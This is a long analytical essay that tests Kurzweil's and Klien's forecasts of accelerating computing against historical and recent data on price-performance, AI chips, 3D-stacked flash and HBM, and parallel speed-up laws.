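The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion over manual calculation, depending on the measure used. He rated every device relative to the speed of calculating by hand. For early machines he used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec, based mainly on how long a machine takes to add and multiply, with addition weighted seven times as heavily. For modern computers he used benchmarks, which are timed runs of standard sets of programs.

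Nordhaus also treated cost differently from Kurzweil. For each machine, he counted interest and depreciation at 10% a year each, spread the total over 2,000 hours of use a year, and added estimated running costs. The table compares doubling times calculated from his growth rates with those from Kurzweil's formula for the middle of each interval.

| Machines compared | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil's formula |
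|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century and 1900–1939 | 63 years | 3.9 years |
| 1900–1939 and 1940s | 13 years | 2.8 years |
| 1940s and 1950s | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 1950s and 1960s | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1960s and 1970s | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 1970s and 1980s | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 1980s and 1990s | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1990s and 2000–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The figures in Nordhaus's column shrink unevenly. Progress was slow until the Second World War, then very fast, then slower for about two decades before picking up again in the 1980s. A statistical test dated the main break to 1944, though neighbouring years couldn't be ruled out with much confidence. Growth was faster in the 1990s than in the 1950s, as Kurzweil says, but extrapolating the 1960s trend would have overestimated progress over the next twenty years.

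The largest disagreement is over the years before 1940, when the data are worst. Nordhaus found 32 early technologies but considered the price and speed data reasonably reliable for only 12. *The Progress of Computing* (2002), an earlier version of his study, describes the 1890 census tabulator, the type of machine that begins Kurzweil's series. The tabulator processed about one punched card every two seconds and could only count, not subtract or multiply, so its "calculations per second" have little in common with those of a later computer.

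Skilled manual calculation could also still compete with machines in the 1940s. In 1946, a Japanese abacus champion competed against the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The abacus user won the addition contest, averaging 75 seconds against 120. If the machines of the time were barely ahead of a skilled abacus user, it seems unlikely that computing performance had followed a smooth curve of accelerating growth over the preceding half-century.

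Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) ran a more formal test in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six historical series, covering data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each measured with and without cost. Five of the series went back to the nineteenth century. They fitted curves whose shape depends on a single number, λ. Growth is exponential when λ is zero, but when λ is negative the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year until it reaches zero. With λ at −0.1, for instance, the doubling time falls by about 0.07 years per year, so a doubling time of three years would reach zero after 43 years and performance would become infinite.

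In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant amount. That supports Kurzweil, because it means a constant doubling time does not fit the long record. It doesn't support his particular curve, however. Nagy and colleagues compared three kinds of faster-than-exponential growth:

- a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date;
- Kurzweil's double exponential;
- two ordinary exponentials joined at a single break.

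The two-part curve did slightly better than the hyperbolic one on five of the six series, and the double exponential came third overall. The differences were too small to choose between them. The estimated dates for reaching infinity were also too uncertain to have any practical meaning.

The choice between the two curves matters a great deal for forecasting, because they fit the past about equally well but only Kurzweil's implies further acceleration. The two-part curve has a constant doubling time after its break. Its weakness is that the result can depend on where the data are divided. As Steve Jurvetson, himself an enthusiast for the long trend, told Nagy and colleagues, "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They therefore used a computer to choose the break, but still warned that a second break could follow and that a good fit to old data is an unreliable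 guide to new data.

The long series are also less independent than they look. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four of them and traces two, Nordhaus's and the one that Nagy and colleagues used, back to Moravec's collection. Nordhaus checked Moravec's numbers against original sources and found that some were wrong. Even so, any agreement between these two series about the 1950s comes partly from their shared list of machines.

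One comparison in the AI Impacts review is favourable to Kurzweil. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended the second of those collections to 2014 and found that instructions per second per dollar had grown by 14.2 powers of ten since 1940. Kurzweil's formula, published in 2001, gives 14.4 for the same period. Both figures amount to an average doubling time of about 18 months.

In 2014, though, the formula's value was about 25 times the one in the Muehlhauser and Rieber series, and the two already differed more than tenfold in 2000. An "instruction" and a "calculation" are different units, and nobody has a reliable way to convert between them. Growth rates are therefore a fairer test than differences in level, such as the 77-fold gap in 2023.

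### The slowdown after 2005

By the 2010s, growth had fallen well below the predicted curve. AI Impacts found that between about 2011 and 2017, the cheapest hardware for 32-bit calculations was on track to improve tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. This means it doubled every three to five years, compared with about every year under the formula.

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) tracked the speed and price of central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, from 2000 to 2022. They measured speed with a family of benchmarks built from real programs. For graphics processors (GPUs), they used an existing collection of 470 price and speed figures at 32 bits. They report growth in base-10 logarithms, so their "8% a year" for recent GPUs means ordinary growth of about 21% a year. The table gives the converted rates.

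| Price-performance | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 57% a year (doubles in 1.5 years) | 23% a year (3.4 years) | 3% a year (21 years) |
| GPUs | no data | 39% a year (2.1 years), from 2006 | 21% a year (3.7 years) |
| Kurzweil's formula | doubles in 1.2 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |

The CPU figures average four benchmarks, whose results diverged after 2015. Two measure how many tasks a machine completes in a given time. Performance per dollar on these kept growing by 10 to 13% a year, because extra cores can work on separate tasks. The other two measure how quickly a machine finishes a single task. On the one that uses floating-point numbers (numbers with a movable decimal point, which scientific programs use), the cost of a given amount of computing rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing pushed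 up the price of suitable machines, and that pandemic shortages raised it further.

Any single estimate of price-performance growth for all computing depends on how much of the work is assumed to run on GPUs. Coyle and Hampton tried three assumptions. If GPUs still did only about 5% of the work by 2022, price-performance grew by about 4% a year after 2015. If they did half, it grew by about 21% a year. Using their share of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers gives 15% a year. All three rates are far below the 59% a year that doubling every 18 months requires, and even further below the yearly doubling on Kurzweil's curve.

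The choice of speed measure can matter even more than the choice of chip. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series appears to contain only CPUs, and its instructions per second per dollar rose about 3,000-fold between 2000 and 2014. Coyle and Hampton's average implies a rise of only about 60-fold over the same years. The two samples contain different chips, and Coyle and Hampton's are mostly server chips, but much of the gap probably reflects the difference between counting instructions and timing useful work. Nordhaus compared counting instructions to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute instead of its speed or fuel economy. Benchmarks can also overstate gains. Nordhaus found signs that everyday programs such as spreadsheets had gained much less between 1992 and 2002 than the scientific programs in the standard tests.

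Kurzweil's formula closely matches the record to 2014 only with a generous measure of speed. With a stricter measure, price-performance fell behind his curve about ten years earlier.

### AI chips and the 18-month forecast

Most of the money now goes into chips for AI, where growth has been faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated the price-performance of 24 such chips sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, it added up the peak speed of every chip sold and divided the total by what buyers had spent, in constant dollars. It measured speed as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A trillion 8-bit operations therefore count the same as half a trillion 16-bit operations, so switching to formats with fewer bits does not by itself raise measured performance.

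On this measure, price-performance grew by 49% a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years. The 90% interval runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes the 18-month doubling time predicted by the Virtual Moore's Law. Inflation hardly matters over such a short period. Without adjusting for it, the growth rate is 45%.

Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the older H100. A three-year series with one such jump is a weak basis for estimating a long-run rate. Drawing a line from the first quarter to the last, instead of fitting one to all twelve, gives growth of about 40% a year and a doubling time of just over two years.

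Chips bought in 2025 offered about 2.35 times as much performance per dollar as those bought in 2023. Doubling every 18 months would have given 2.5 times, so Klien's rate was nearly right for those two years. Kurzweil's formula predicted 4.7 times. This comparison uses only growth, so it doesn't depend on what counts as one calculation. Price-performance was already behind Kurzweil's curve in 2023 and had fallen further behind by 2025.

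Applying Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year to his own figure of 130 billion cps per dollar in 2023 delays his milestones. The first, 10¹⁶ cps for $1,000, moves from 2023 to about 2034. The same amount for one cent moves from 2037 to about 2063. The last, 10²⁶ cps for $1,000, moves from 2049 to about 2092, or anywhere from 2077 to 2112 across the range of Epoch AI's estimate. Dates that far away are not reliable predictions, but the delays show how much the original timetable depended on the growth rate itself rising, and not just on exponential growth.

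A longer comparison covers almost exactly the period since Klien made his forecast. Nvidia launched its P100, a GPU for data centres, in 2016, and its GB300 was among the best-selling AI chips of 2025. Doubling every 18 months, as forecast, would give a 64-fold gain over those nine years. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100, again weighted by the number of bits. That beats the forecast, with a doubling time of about 1.2 years. But the GB300 also costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose only about 37-fold. That is more than the 23-fold gain that Moore's two-year doubling would have given, but well short of 64-fold.

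Klien predicted that "computer performance" would at least double every 18 months. If he meant the speed of the best single processor, the forecast held for Nvidia's chips. It was too high for performance per dollar, the measure Kurzweil's curve is based on, and very far off for the speed of an ordinary CPU on a single task.

Part of the shortfall comes from Nvidia's prices rather than its engineering. The GB300 would have met the 64-fold target if it had cost about three times as much as the P100 instead of 5.5 times. The TPU v6e, which Google designs for its own data centres, delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 and roughly 90 times as much as the P100. By that comparison the Virtual Moore's Law has held, but the comparison uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and what customers pay Nvidia for its chips. An outside buyer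 would presumably have to pay Google a margin too.

### Which machines and which price?

Long-run charts of computing usually show only the best machines of their time. Kurzweil plotted famous ones. Nagy and colleagues sensibly kept only machines that set a new record, because historical data have many gaps and a list of records is easier to define than a complete list of computers. However, a series of records can never fall, and it is weak evidence of what people bought.

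In late 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought less than 40% of the performance that a dollar spent on TPU v6e chips did. Earlier that year, buyers spent as much as $4.4 billion in one quarter on Nvidia's H20, a reduced-performance chip designed for the Chinese market under American export controls. The H20 provided only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The gap between the best and the average changes as sales shift from one chip to another, so average performance per dollar can grow at a different rate from the best.

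Charts that plot only record-setting hardware can also switch from one kind of chip to another without showing the change. Enthusiasts have extended Kurzweil's curve into the 2020s by moving from Intel's CPUs to Nvidia's GPUs and then to chips designed only for AI. Everything Intel has made in roughly the past fifteen years falls below the line. The curve fairly represents what AI developers can buy, since they have made the same switches, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that all computing has become cheaper at the same pace.

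Measuring by peak speed can also overstate progress. Epoch AI takes its speeds from manufacturers' specifications and warns that real performance can be very different, because it depends on the software, on how fast data reaches the chip, and on the connections between chips. This wouldn't affect the trend if programs always achieved the same share of peak speed, but that share can fall when calculating speed improves faster than memory or networks. The effective gain is then smaller than the specifications suggest.

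Price can also be measured in several ways. The purchase price of a chip excludes the rest of the server, the building and the electricity. Nordhaus included running costs because they had been a large part of the total cost of many computers. Rental prices cover all of these, but they also reflect how much competition there is. Coyle and Hampton found that the price of renting computers from Amazon in Britain fell fastest around late 2013, when another supplier entered the market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s. Purchase price data can also miss sudden changes. Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips over their whole period on sale, so its figures would not show the effect of a temporary shortage. Its figures also stop at the end of 2025.

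Between 1970 and 2002, the price of computing power fell by 35% a year by Nordhaus's measure, while the American government's price index for computers fell by 12% a year. Some of the gap arises because the index also covered printers and storage, and some because statisticians mostly adjusted for a computer's components and not for how fast it ran programs. The enthusiasts were right that official figures understated progress for decades. For CPUs, the gap disappears after 2015, when Coyle and Hampton's series and the official chip index show almost the same slow decline in price.

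### Could the steeper curve still recover?

Defenders of the double exponential argue that a decade of slow growth in the recent data does not refute Kurzweil's theory, because a trend over a few years captures only one technology as it matures. They add that anyone who assumed a constant rate of growth at any time in the past century would have underestimated later growth.

The historical claim is wrong, at least on Nordhaus's figures, because growth was slower in the 1970s and 1980s than in the two decades before. The other argument is stronger, since a short series can mislead. But computing has already changed technology twice since CPUs slowed down, first to GPUs and then to chips built mainly for AI. Each change raised growth above the CPU rate, but neither brought it to a doubling every year. Growth was about 39% a year for GPUs at their best and has been about 49% for AI chips.

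Prices could also fall without any advance in the chips if factories became cheaper to run or competition reduced Nvidia's margins. The gap between the GB300 and Google's TPU v6e gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Closing it would multiply performance per dollar by about 2.5, a little over one doubling. But a cut in margins can happen only once, and the curve requires another doubling every eleven months, then even faster.

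At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on an average mix of AI chips bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second. Kurzweil's formula gives 2.8 × 10¹⁸ for 2030, about 16,000 times as much. To reach that level, price-performance would have to double about fourteen times, or once every three to four months from the start of 2026. Starting from the TPU v6e, the best chip per dollar in Epoch AI's data, would remove only one or two of those doublings.

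## How much can stacking chips in three dimensions add?

Manufacturers can add layers to a chip even when they can't fit more transistors across its surface. Klien put this first among his five developments, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional computing to take over once the transistors on flat chips stopped shrinking. Manufacturers now use "3D" for at least four ways of building upwards, which differ in how many layers are practical and whether the added layers do any calculating.

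### Four ways to build upwards

Stacking has gone furthest in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. To make 3D NAND, the usual type of flash, a factory coats a wafer (a disc of silicon later cut into chips) with alternating films. It etches narrow holes through all the films and lines the holes with silicon and a material that traps electric charge. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting film, so one round of etching produces many layers of cells at once. Samsung (2013) announced the first mass production of 3D NAND in August of that year.

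High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of finished chips of DRAM, a computer's fast working memory. The manufacturer grinds each bare chip, or die, down to a few dozen micrometres, pierces it with hundreds of holes and runs electrodes through them to connect the stack vertically. Klien explained this in a technical note to the 2016 Lifeboat Foundation article, where he also wrote that Nvidia's P100 had 150 billion transistors if one included the memory "soldered" on top. The memory sits beside the P100's processor on a shared silicon base. The processor has about 15 billion transistors, so roughly nine-tenths of Klien's total are memory cells. HBM is a large business in 2026, and Samsung (2026) dates mass production of its newest generation, HBM4, to February.

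Manufacturers can also bond another die directly to a processor. Since 2022 AMD has sold desktop processors with an extra die of cache, a small, fast store for data the processor is about to need. The added die tripled the cache of the first model, but the processor underneath had to run at a lower clock speed. AMD later moved the cache below the processor so that the processor, which gets hotter, could touch the cooler.

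The most ambitious version puts one transistor on top of another, in a design called a complementary field-effect transistor. Modern logic circuits use transistors in pairs of opposite types, which normally sit side by side. Stacking the pair would at best halve the area it takes up. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have all shown experimental versions, but no processor on sale in 2026 uses the design.

In the 2014 Lifeboat Foundation article, Klien distinguished stacking from the "3D tri-gate" transistors Intel was already selling, which were only taller and thinner than earlier ones and did not sit on top of one another. A later reply on the same page, apparently also his, points out that Intel's chips had gone from 8 metal layers to 13 over eight generations. Those layers carry wiring and contain no transistors. Klien also admitted that nobody knew how soon stacking would succeed in processors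 as it had in flash memory.

### How fast layer counts have grown

Klien thought in 2014 that it "wouldn't be that hard" for Samsung to go from 32 layers of flash to 64 and then 128. Manufacturers have since gone well past 128. The last column of the table shows how many layers there would be if the number had doubled every 18 months from 48 in 2015.

| Start of mass production | Maker | Layers | Layers at an 18-month doubling time |
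|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Samsung | 24 | – |
| May 2014 | Samsung | 32 | – |
| August 2015 | Samsung | 48 | 48 |
| June 2023 | SK hynix | 238 | about 1,800 |
| April 2024 | Samsung | 286 | about 2,600 |
| November 2024 | SK hynix | 321 | about 3,500 |
| July 2026 (press report) | Samsung | about 430 | about 7,500 |

The 2015 entry comes from Samsung (2015), and both SK hynix entries come from SK hynix's (2024) announcement of its 321-layer chip. TrendForce's *The Race to 400-Layer NAND* (2026) gives the date for 286 layers.

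The last row is less certain. TrendForce's *Samsung Unveils Industry-First 400+ Layer V10 BV-NAND* (2026) relays a Korean newspaper's July report that Samsung was already mass-producing the chip and supplying it to Nvidia, but in August The Indian Express' *Samsung Electronics launches next-generation AI memory technology* still called it a prototype. The figure of 430 layers comes from Shaik's *Samsung's groundbreaking new storage could be limited to on-device AI products* (2026), which reported in December that Samsung might keep the chip for expensive phones and laptops.

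Samsung took two years to go from 24 layers to 48. The next ninefold increase took the industry eleven years, an average doubling time of about three and a half years. The rate is almost the same without the uncertain last row, which leaves 321 layers as the endpoint. TechRadar's *Samsung plans record-breaking 400-layer NAND chip* reports that Samsung plans to reach 1,000 layers by 2030. Even if it succeeds, the number of layers will have doubled only about every three to four years.

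Klien's 18-month doubling time applied to computer performance, not strictly to the number of layers. But stacked flash was his main example in 2014 and the first one he gave in 2016, and its layer count has grown at less than half the rate his law requires.

Storage per square millimetre has grown somewhat faster than the number of layers, because engineers have also packed the holes closer together and put the control circuits under the cells. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to reveal 500-plus-layer NAND with 1.5Tb per die in February*, Samsung's flash with three bits per cell went from 11.55 gigabits per square millimetre in a 2022 design to 28 in the paper on its 400-layer design. A chip with more than 500 layers, which Samsung will present in February 2027, reaches 42, a doubling about every 2.7 years from the 2022 design. These are conference figures, and Tom's Hardware warns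 that some designs reach the market late, in altered form or not at all.

Klien's most specific storage forecast came true. He expected flash drives to hold more than hard drives within "a couple years", and by 2016 Samsung was selling a 15-terabyte flash drive, while the largest hard drives held about 10 terabytes.

### What another layer costs

Flat flash chips had become hard to shrink further, and stacking let manufacturers go back to larger cells. Klien gave the example of a Samsung drive he recommended in 2014, which had features 42 nanometres wide, while competing flat chips had features of 19 nanometres. The larger cell takes up (42 × 42)/(19 × 19), or 4.9 times, the area, so 32 layers should hold about 6.5 times as much as one flat layer of small cells. Samsung's real gain in output per wafer was a little over twofold, partly because the vertical holes need more room than the 42-nanometre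 label suggests. The larger cells also made the memory last longer. The trade was sensible, but it can happen only once, and growth since then has had to come from more layers and tighter packing.

Adding layers has become harder because the holes get too deep to etch straight. Samsung made its 48 layers of 2015 in one section. SK hynix builds its 321 layers in three sections of 107 and then connects them electrically. Samsung's 400-layer chip also has three sections, which average about 143 layers each if the total is 430. The number of layers that one round of etching can handle has therefore only doubled or tripled in eleven years, and the rest of the increase comes from doing the etching, which is the hardest step, three times.

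Tall stacks also cause trouble elsewhere on the chip. Samsung's *V10 BV-NAND*, an interview with four engineers who worked on the 400-layer design, describes wafers that warped under the stress of so many films, and growing capacitance in the layers, which increases power use and slows the chip. KED Global's *Samsung to unveil 400-layer bonding vertical NAND for AI servers by 2026* adds that stacking 300 or more layers had often damaged the control circuits underneath. Samsung solved this by making the cells and the control circuits on separate wafers and bonding them together, which means processing a second wafer for every wafer of memory.

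SK hynix planned its next chip to be in the 400-layer class but settled for 375 layers because taller stacks are difficult to manufacture, according to a Korean report cited by TrendForce. TechSpot reports that people inside the company have still been calling it the "400-layer" product. Samsung has begun trial production of taller chips, including one with 576 layers, but only about 30% of the chips reportedly work.

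A simple model shows why the cost of each layer matters more as stacks grow. Let F be the part of a wafer's cost that doesn't depend on the number of layers, c the cost of adding one layer, and n the number of layers. Storage is proportional to n, so the cost per unit of storage is (F + c·n)/n, or F/n + c. Adding layers spreads the fixed cost over more storage, but the cost per unit can never fall below c. The table uses made-up values, F = 100 and c = 1.

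| Layers | Cost per unit of storage | Fall from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3.08 | – |
| 96 | 2.04 | 34% |
| 192 | 1.52 | 26% |
| 384 | 1.26 | 17% |
| 768 | 1.13 | 10% |

Every row doubles the number of layers, but each doubling saves less than the one before. Under Moore's law, each shrink roughly doubled the number of components on a wafer while the wafer's cost rose far less, so the saving could repeat for decades. For stacking to keep reducing costs steadily, manufacturers also have to keep making each layer cheaper. They have managed this to some extent. SK hynix claims its 321-layer chip improved productivity by 59% over the 238-layer one, with only 35% more layers.

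Storing more bits in each cell also increases capacity, with similarly shrinking gains. A third bit adds 50%, a fourth 33%, and a fifth 25%, while each doubles the number of charge levels the chip has to distinguish. Solidigm plans to present a five-bit chip in 2027 that fits 31 gigabits into a square millimetre with only 240 layers, but it has to distinguish 32 levels in each cell.

### What happened to the price per bit

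The one-terabyte version of the Samsung drive that Klien praised cost about $700 when it went on sale in 2014. Ordinary drives of that capacity sold for around $50 in 2023, when the industry had a glut. The price fell 14-fold in nine years, halving about every 2.4 years. Halving every 18 months would have brought it down to $11. The comparison slightly overstates how much flash prices fell, because the 2014 drive was a premium model and the 2023 price is for a basic one.

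Prices have since risen. Borecraft's *Kioxia ramps 332-layer NAND as Samsung and SK Hynix pull back*, a blog post written with AI assistance from trade reports, says contract prices rose 70 to 75% in the second quarter of 2026 alone. That increase cancels almost two years of decline at the earlier rate. The tallest stacks yet were nearing the market at the time, but prices rose because AI companies wanted more memory than the factories could supply. By late November some spot prices had dropped by more than 20%, and the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices to fall by up to 5% at the start of 2027.

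So additional layers were not bringing buyers lower prices in 2026, though that may well be temporary. The supply forecast is more informative about the technology than prices are. TrendForce expects the number of bits manufactured to grow by 25 to 30% in 2027, a rate that would double output in about three years.

### Why memory stacks more easily than logic

Flash memory has reached hundreds of layers while processors have barely reached two, mainly because of heat. Suppose each layer of a stack gives off q watts per square centimetre and only the top surface has a cooler. A stack of n layers then sends n·q watts through each square centimetre of the cooler. If R is the cooler's thermal resistance, meaning the temperature rise for each watt per square centimetre, the top layer runs n·q·R degrees hotter than the coolant.

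The lower layers get hotter still because their heat has to pass through the layers above them. If the boundary between two neighbouring layers has resistance r, the bottom layer is hotter than the top one by q·r·n(n − 1)/2. Doubling the number of layers doubles the temperature rise at the top and roughly quadruples the difference between top and bottom. A processor that runs 40°C above its coolant would run 160°C above it in a stack of four identical processors, even if heat passed between the layers without resistance.

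Designers can keep a stack of n layers cool by cutting each layer's power to 1/n. But then the stack uses no more power than a single layer did, and it calculates no faster unless each operation takes less energy. Stacking does save some energy by shortening the wires. Two slow layers can also be more efficient than one fast layer, since a slower clock allows a lower voltage, but transistor leakage limits how far designers can lower it.

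Flash mostly avoids the problem because very little of it is active at once. To read data, the chip selects one layer in a block of cells, and the other layers only need a voltage that lets the signal through. Even this standby voltage became a burden in the 400-layer chip, so Samsung's engineers cut it by more than 70% in unused sections during writing.

DRAM tolerates less heat than a processor does, because its cells leak charge and the chip has to refresh them constantly. *A3D-MoE*, a 2025 design for running language models on memory stacked over logic, uses the industry-standard limit of 95°C for the memory. It calculates from that limit how much power the whole system may use, so the memory's heat tolerance limits how fast the processor can run.

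Manufacturing defects are the other obstacle. One bad bond can ruin a whole stack of finished dies, so the success rates of the bonds multiply. If each bond works 99% of the time, a stack with 16 bonds works 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, of the time. At 95% per bond, only 44% of the stacks work, and the manufacturer has to throw away the rest, including the good dies inside. Each time the number of bonds doubles, the failure rate per bond has to fall by about half to keep the same overall success rate, so a stack with 32 bonds would need 99.5% per bond to work 85% of the time.

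Memory also tolerates defects better than processors do. Its cells are all alike, so a manufacturer can include spare rows and switch them in where others fail, while a processor usually has no spare for a faulty control circuit. Testing each die before stacking also helps, though it adds cost. Even with these advantages, the number of dies in an HBM stack has grown slowly. The P100 of 2016 used stacks of four memory dies, and designs from 2025 typically use twelve, a doubling time of nearly six years.

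### Putting memory on top of a processor

HBM normally sits beside the processor because moving it on top makes both too hot. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) describes a simulation of HBM on top of the processor, which the Belgian research centre imec presented in December 2025. The model had four memory stacks, each with twelve dies, directly on a graphics processor, with the cooler above the memory. Under a realistic AI training load, the processor peaked at 141.7°C, compared with 69.1°C when the memory was beside it with the same cooling.

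Imec then brought the peak temperature down to 70.8°C by merging memory stacks, improving how the silicon conducts heat, cooling the package from both sides and halving the processor's clock speed. The slower clock alone lowered the peak from 120°C to below 100°C, but it made training steps 28% slower. Imec still counts the result as a gain because the stacked version does more work per unit of package area.

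That is a good measure for a data centre that is short of space or needs its chips very close together, but it isn't price-performance. The buyer pays for a processor that runs at half speed, more difficult assembly, and cooling on two sides, and imec's figures don't include these costs. The study is also a simulation, so the accuracy of its temperatures depends on how well the model represents a package that nobody has built yet.

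A second simulation, *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (2026), starts from a similar arrangement that reaches 121.7°C. It replaces the ordinary memory stacks with a block in which memory alternates with heat-conducting sections. With silicon in those sections and a block 3 millimetres high, the peak temperature falls to 103.4°C for the same amount of memory. Copper or diamond lowers it by tens of degrees more. Better conductors therefore allow a taller block, but with every material the temperature rises steadily as the block grows from 3 to 10 millimetres. The study identifies height as the main constraint.

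Manufacturers are still interested in stacking memory on processors because short vertical connections can deliver data faster than horizontal wires, and slow memory holds back many AI programs. KitGuru's *Nvidia and SK Hynix are reportedly working on a new GPU architecture* says that SK hynix was recruiting processor designers to help it put HBM4 directly on top of processors, but HBM4 was released in the usual position beside the processor. In August 2026 Samsung showed a concept model of memory stacked above an AI processor, called zHBM. Samsung claims it has about eight times the performance of HBM5 and less than half the thermal resistance. Neither is on sale, so nobody outside the company can check the comparison.

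### What became of the sixth paradigm?

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional computing to come from circuits built from individual molecules rather than from stacked chips. In the talk that Edge published around 2002, he said that this molecular computing had gone from controversial to universally accepted as feasible in about four years. He was sure it would arrive "in plenty of time before Moore's Law runs out". Kurzweil (2007) said in a lecture that a circuit based on carbon nanotubes was due on the market the following year.

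Nanotubes have not replaced silicon in any mainstream processor. In 2019 a team at MIT built a working 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, about half the 29,000 transistors in the processor of IBM's 1981 personal computer. Nanotube processors would have to improve extraordinarily fast to catch up with silicon chips that now contain more than a hundred billion transistors.

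His supporters can answer that the material was a detail and that manufacturers did start building chips in three dimensions, using silicon. Klien had already suggested stacked silicon as a possible sixth paradigm in 2014. The timing also fits, since Samsung began mass-producing stacked flash about eleven years after Kurzweil said the change would take ten or fifteen. He deserves credit for forecasting that the industry would build upwards once it struggled to build smaller, especially since he did so when most chips were still shrinking on schedule.

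Stacking memory is a weak answer to the question of where faster computing will come from. Kurzweil's model for three-dimensional computing was the brain, where all the connections work at once. In stacked flash memory, nearly every layer is idle at any given moment, and none calculates. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) lets a flat processor work faster by supplying it with data, but the processor still calculates in a single layer of transistors.

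The brain can be densely packed in three dimensions because it runs slowly and so produces little heat. It uses only about 20 watts, and blood vessels throughout it carry the heat away. A leading AI processor uses more than 1,000 watts and loses nearly all of that heat through its surface. To stack such processors as densely as brain tissue, engineers would have to make each operation use far less energy or find a way to cool the inside of the stack.

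## How much can parallel and specialised chips add?

The second development Klien cites is chips with thousands of cores. Unlike stacked memory, these speed up calculation itself. He says Intel's processors had been improving by about 10% a year, while Nvidia's new Titan X graphics card ran AI instructions 566% faster than the previous year's model. He adds that Nvidia had sped up neural network training 50-fold in three years.

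Klien doesn't say which test produced the 10%, but it fairly describes ordinary programs on chips with two to four cores. The 566% is easier to trace. *NVIDIA Announces “NVIDIA Titan X” Video Card* (Smith, 2016) lists 44 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the new card and 6.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second for the old one, and 44 is 566% more than 6.6. At 32 bits, the new card performed 11 trillion operations per second, a gain of 67%. It also cost 20% more and came out sixteen and a half months later, so 32-bit speed was doubling about every 22 months and speed per dollar about every 35.

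The old card had no fast 8-bit instructions, so a program that needed only 8-bit numbers benefited from the new card's instructions, though by less than 566%. Nvidia put the same instructions into a server card, the P40, whose peak 8-bit speed is nearly seven times the peak 32-bit speed of the earlier M40. In Nvidia's own tests, the P40 ran trained networks up to four times as fast as the M40. Nvidia could switch from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic only once.

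The 50-fold figure comes from a talk that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in January 2016. In *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, Huang credits chips, systems, compilers and algorithms together and names no benchmark. Nvidia's slides from two months later, *Deep Learning on GPUs* (2016), show a fivefold gain in two years for a single card training AlexNet, an image-recognition network. At that pace, the gain over three years would be about 11-fold, so the rest of the 50-fold gain may have come from using several cards at once.

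Nvidia certainly reached a similar figure that way a year later. Its *AI for Industry* (2017) claims "over 80x" in three years, but the chart compares one K80 card with eight V100s. The number of cards accounts for a factor of eight. Each card had also become about ten times as fast, which is still a doubling every eleven months.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Eight processors rarely do a job eight times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others. Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframes at IBM, worked out the consequences in 1967. Suppose a job takes time a + b on one processor, where a is the part that has to run in sequence and b is the part that processors can share. With n processors, it takes a + b/n. If p is the sequential fraction, a/(a + b), then the speed-up is

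S(n) = (a + b)/(a + b/n) = 1/(p + (1 − p)/n)

As n grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/p. If 10% of the work is sequential, no number of processors can make the job more than ten times as fast. In that case, doubling from four processors to eight raises the speed by 53%, while doubling from 64 to 128 raises it by 7%.

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems. A weather forecaster with a hundred times as many processors uses a finer grid rather than producing the same forecast faster. Suppose the sequential part of the work stays fixed at a, while the shared part grows with the number of processors, from b to b·n. Then n processors complete a + b·n units of work in the time that one completes a + b. The speed-up is p + (1 − p)·n, where p = a/(a + b) is the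 sequential fraction on one processor, and it grows without limit as n increases.

| Processors | Amdahl: same job, 10% sequential | Gustafson: job grows with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 times | 9.1 times |
| 100 | 9.2 times | 90 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 times | 900 times |

Both formulas are correct. In Gustafson's case with 1,000 processors, the sequential part is about 0.01% of the enlarged job, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives a speedup of 900. The formulas are based on different assumptions about what people want from a computer. Klien's many-core argument holds when more computing means more work done, but not when someone is waiting for one fixed chain of steps to finish.

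### Why neural networks suit parallel chips

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function F to the sum. With three inputs, its output is F(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃). Neurons in the same layer don't need each other's results, so a layer of 10,000 neurons with 10,000 inputs each requires 100 million multiplications that a chip can do in any order. Only the layers have to run one after another.

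Training provides a second source of parallel work. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, works out how each weight should change to reduce the errors, and updates all the weights. The examples in a batch don't depend on each other, so the computer can process them at the same time. Batching also lets the chip read each weight from memory once and use it for every example.

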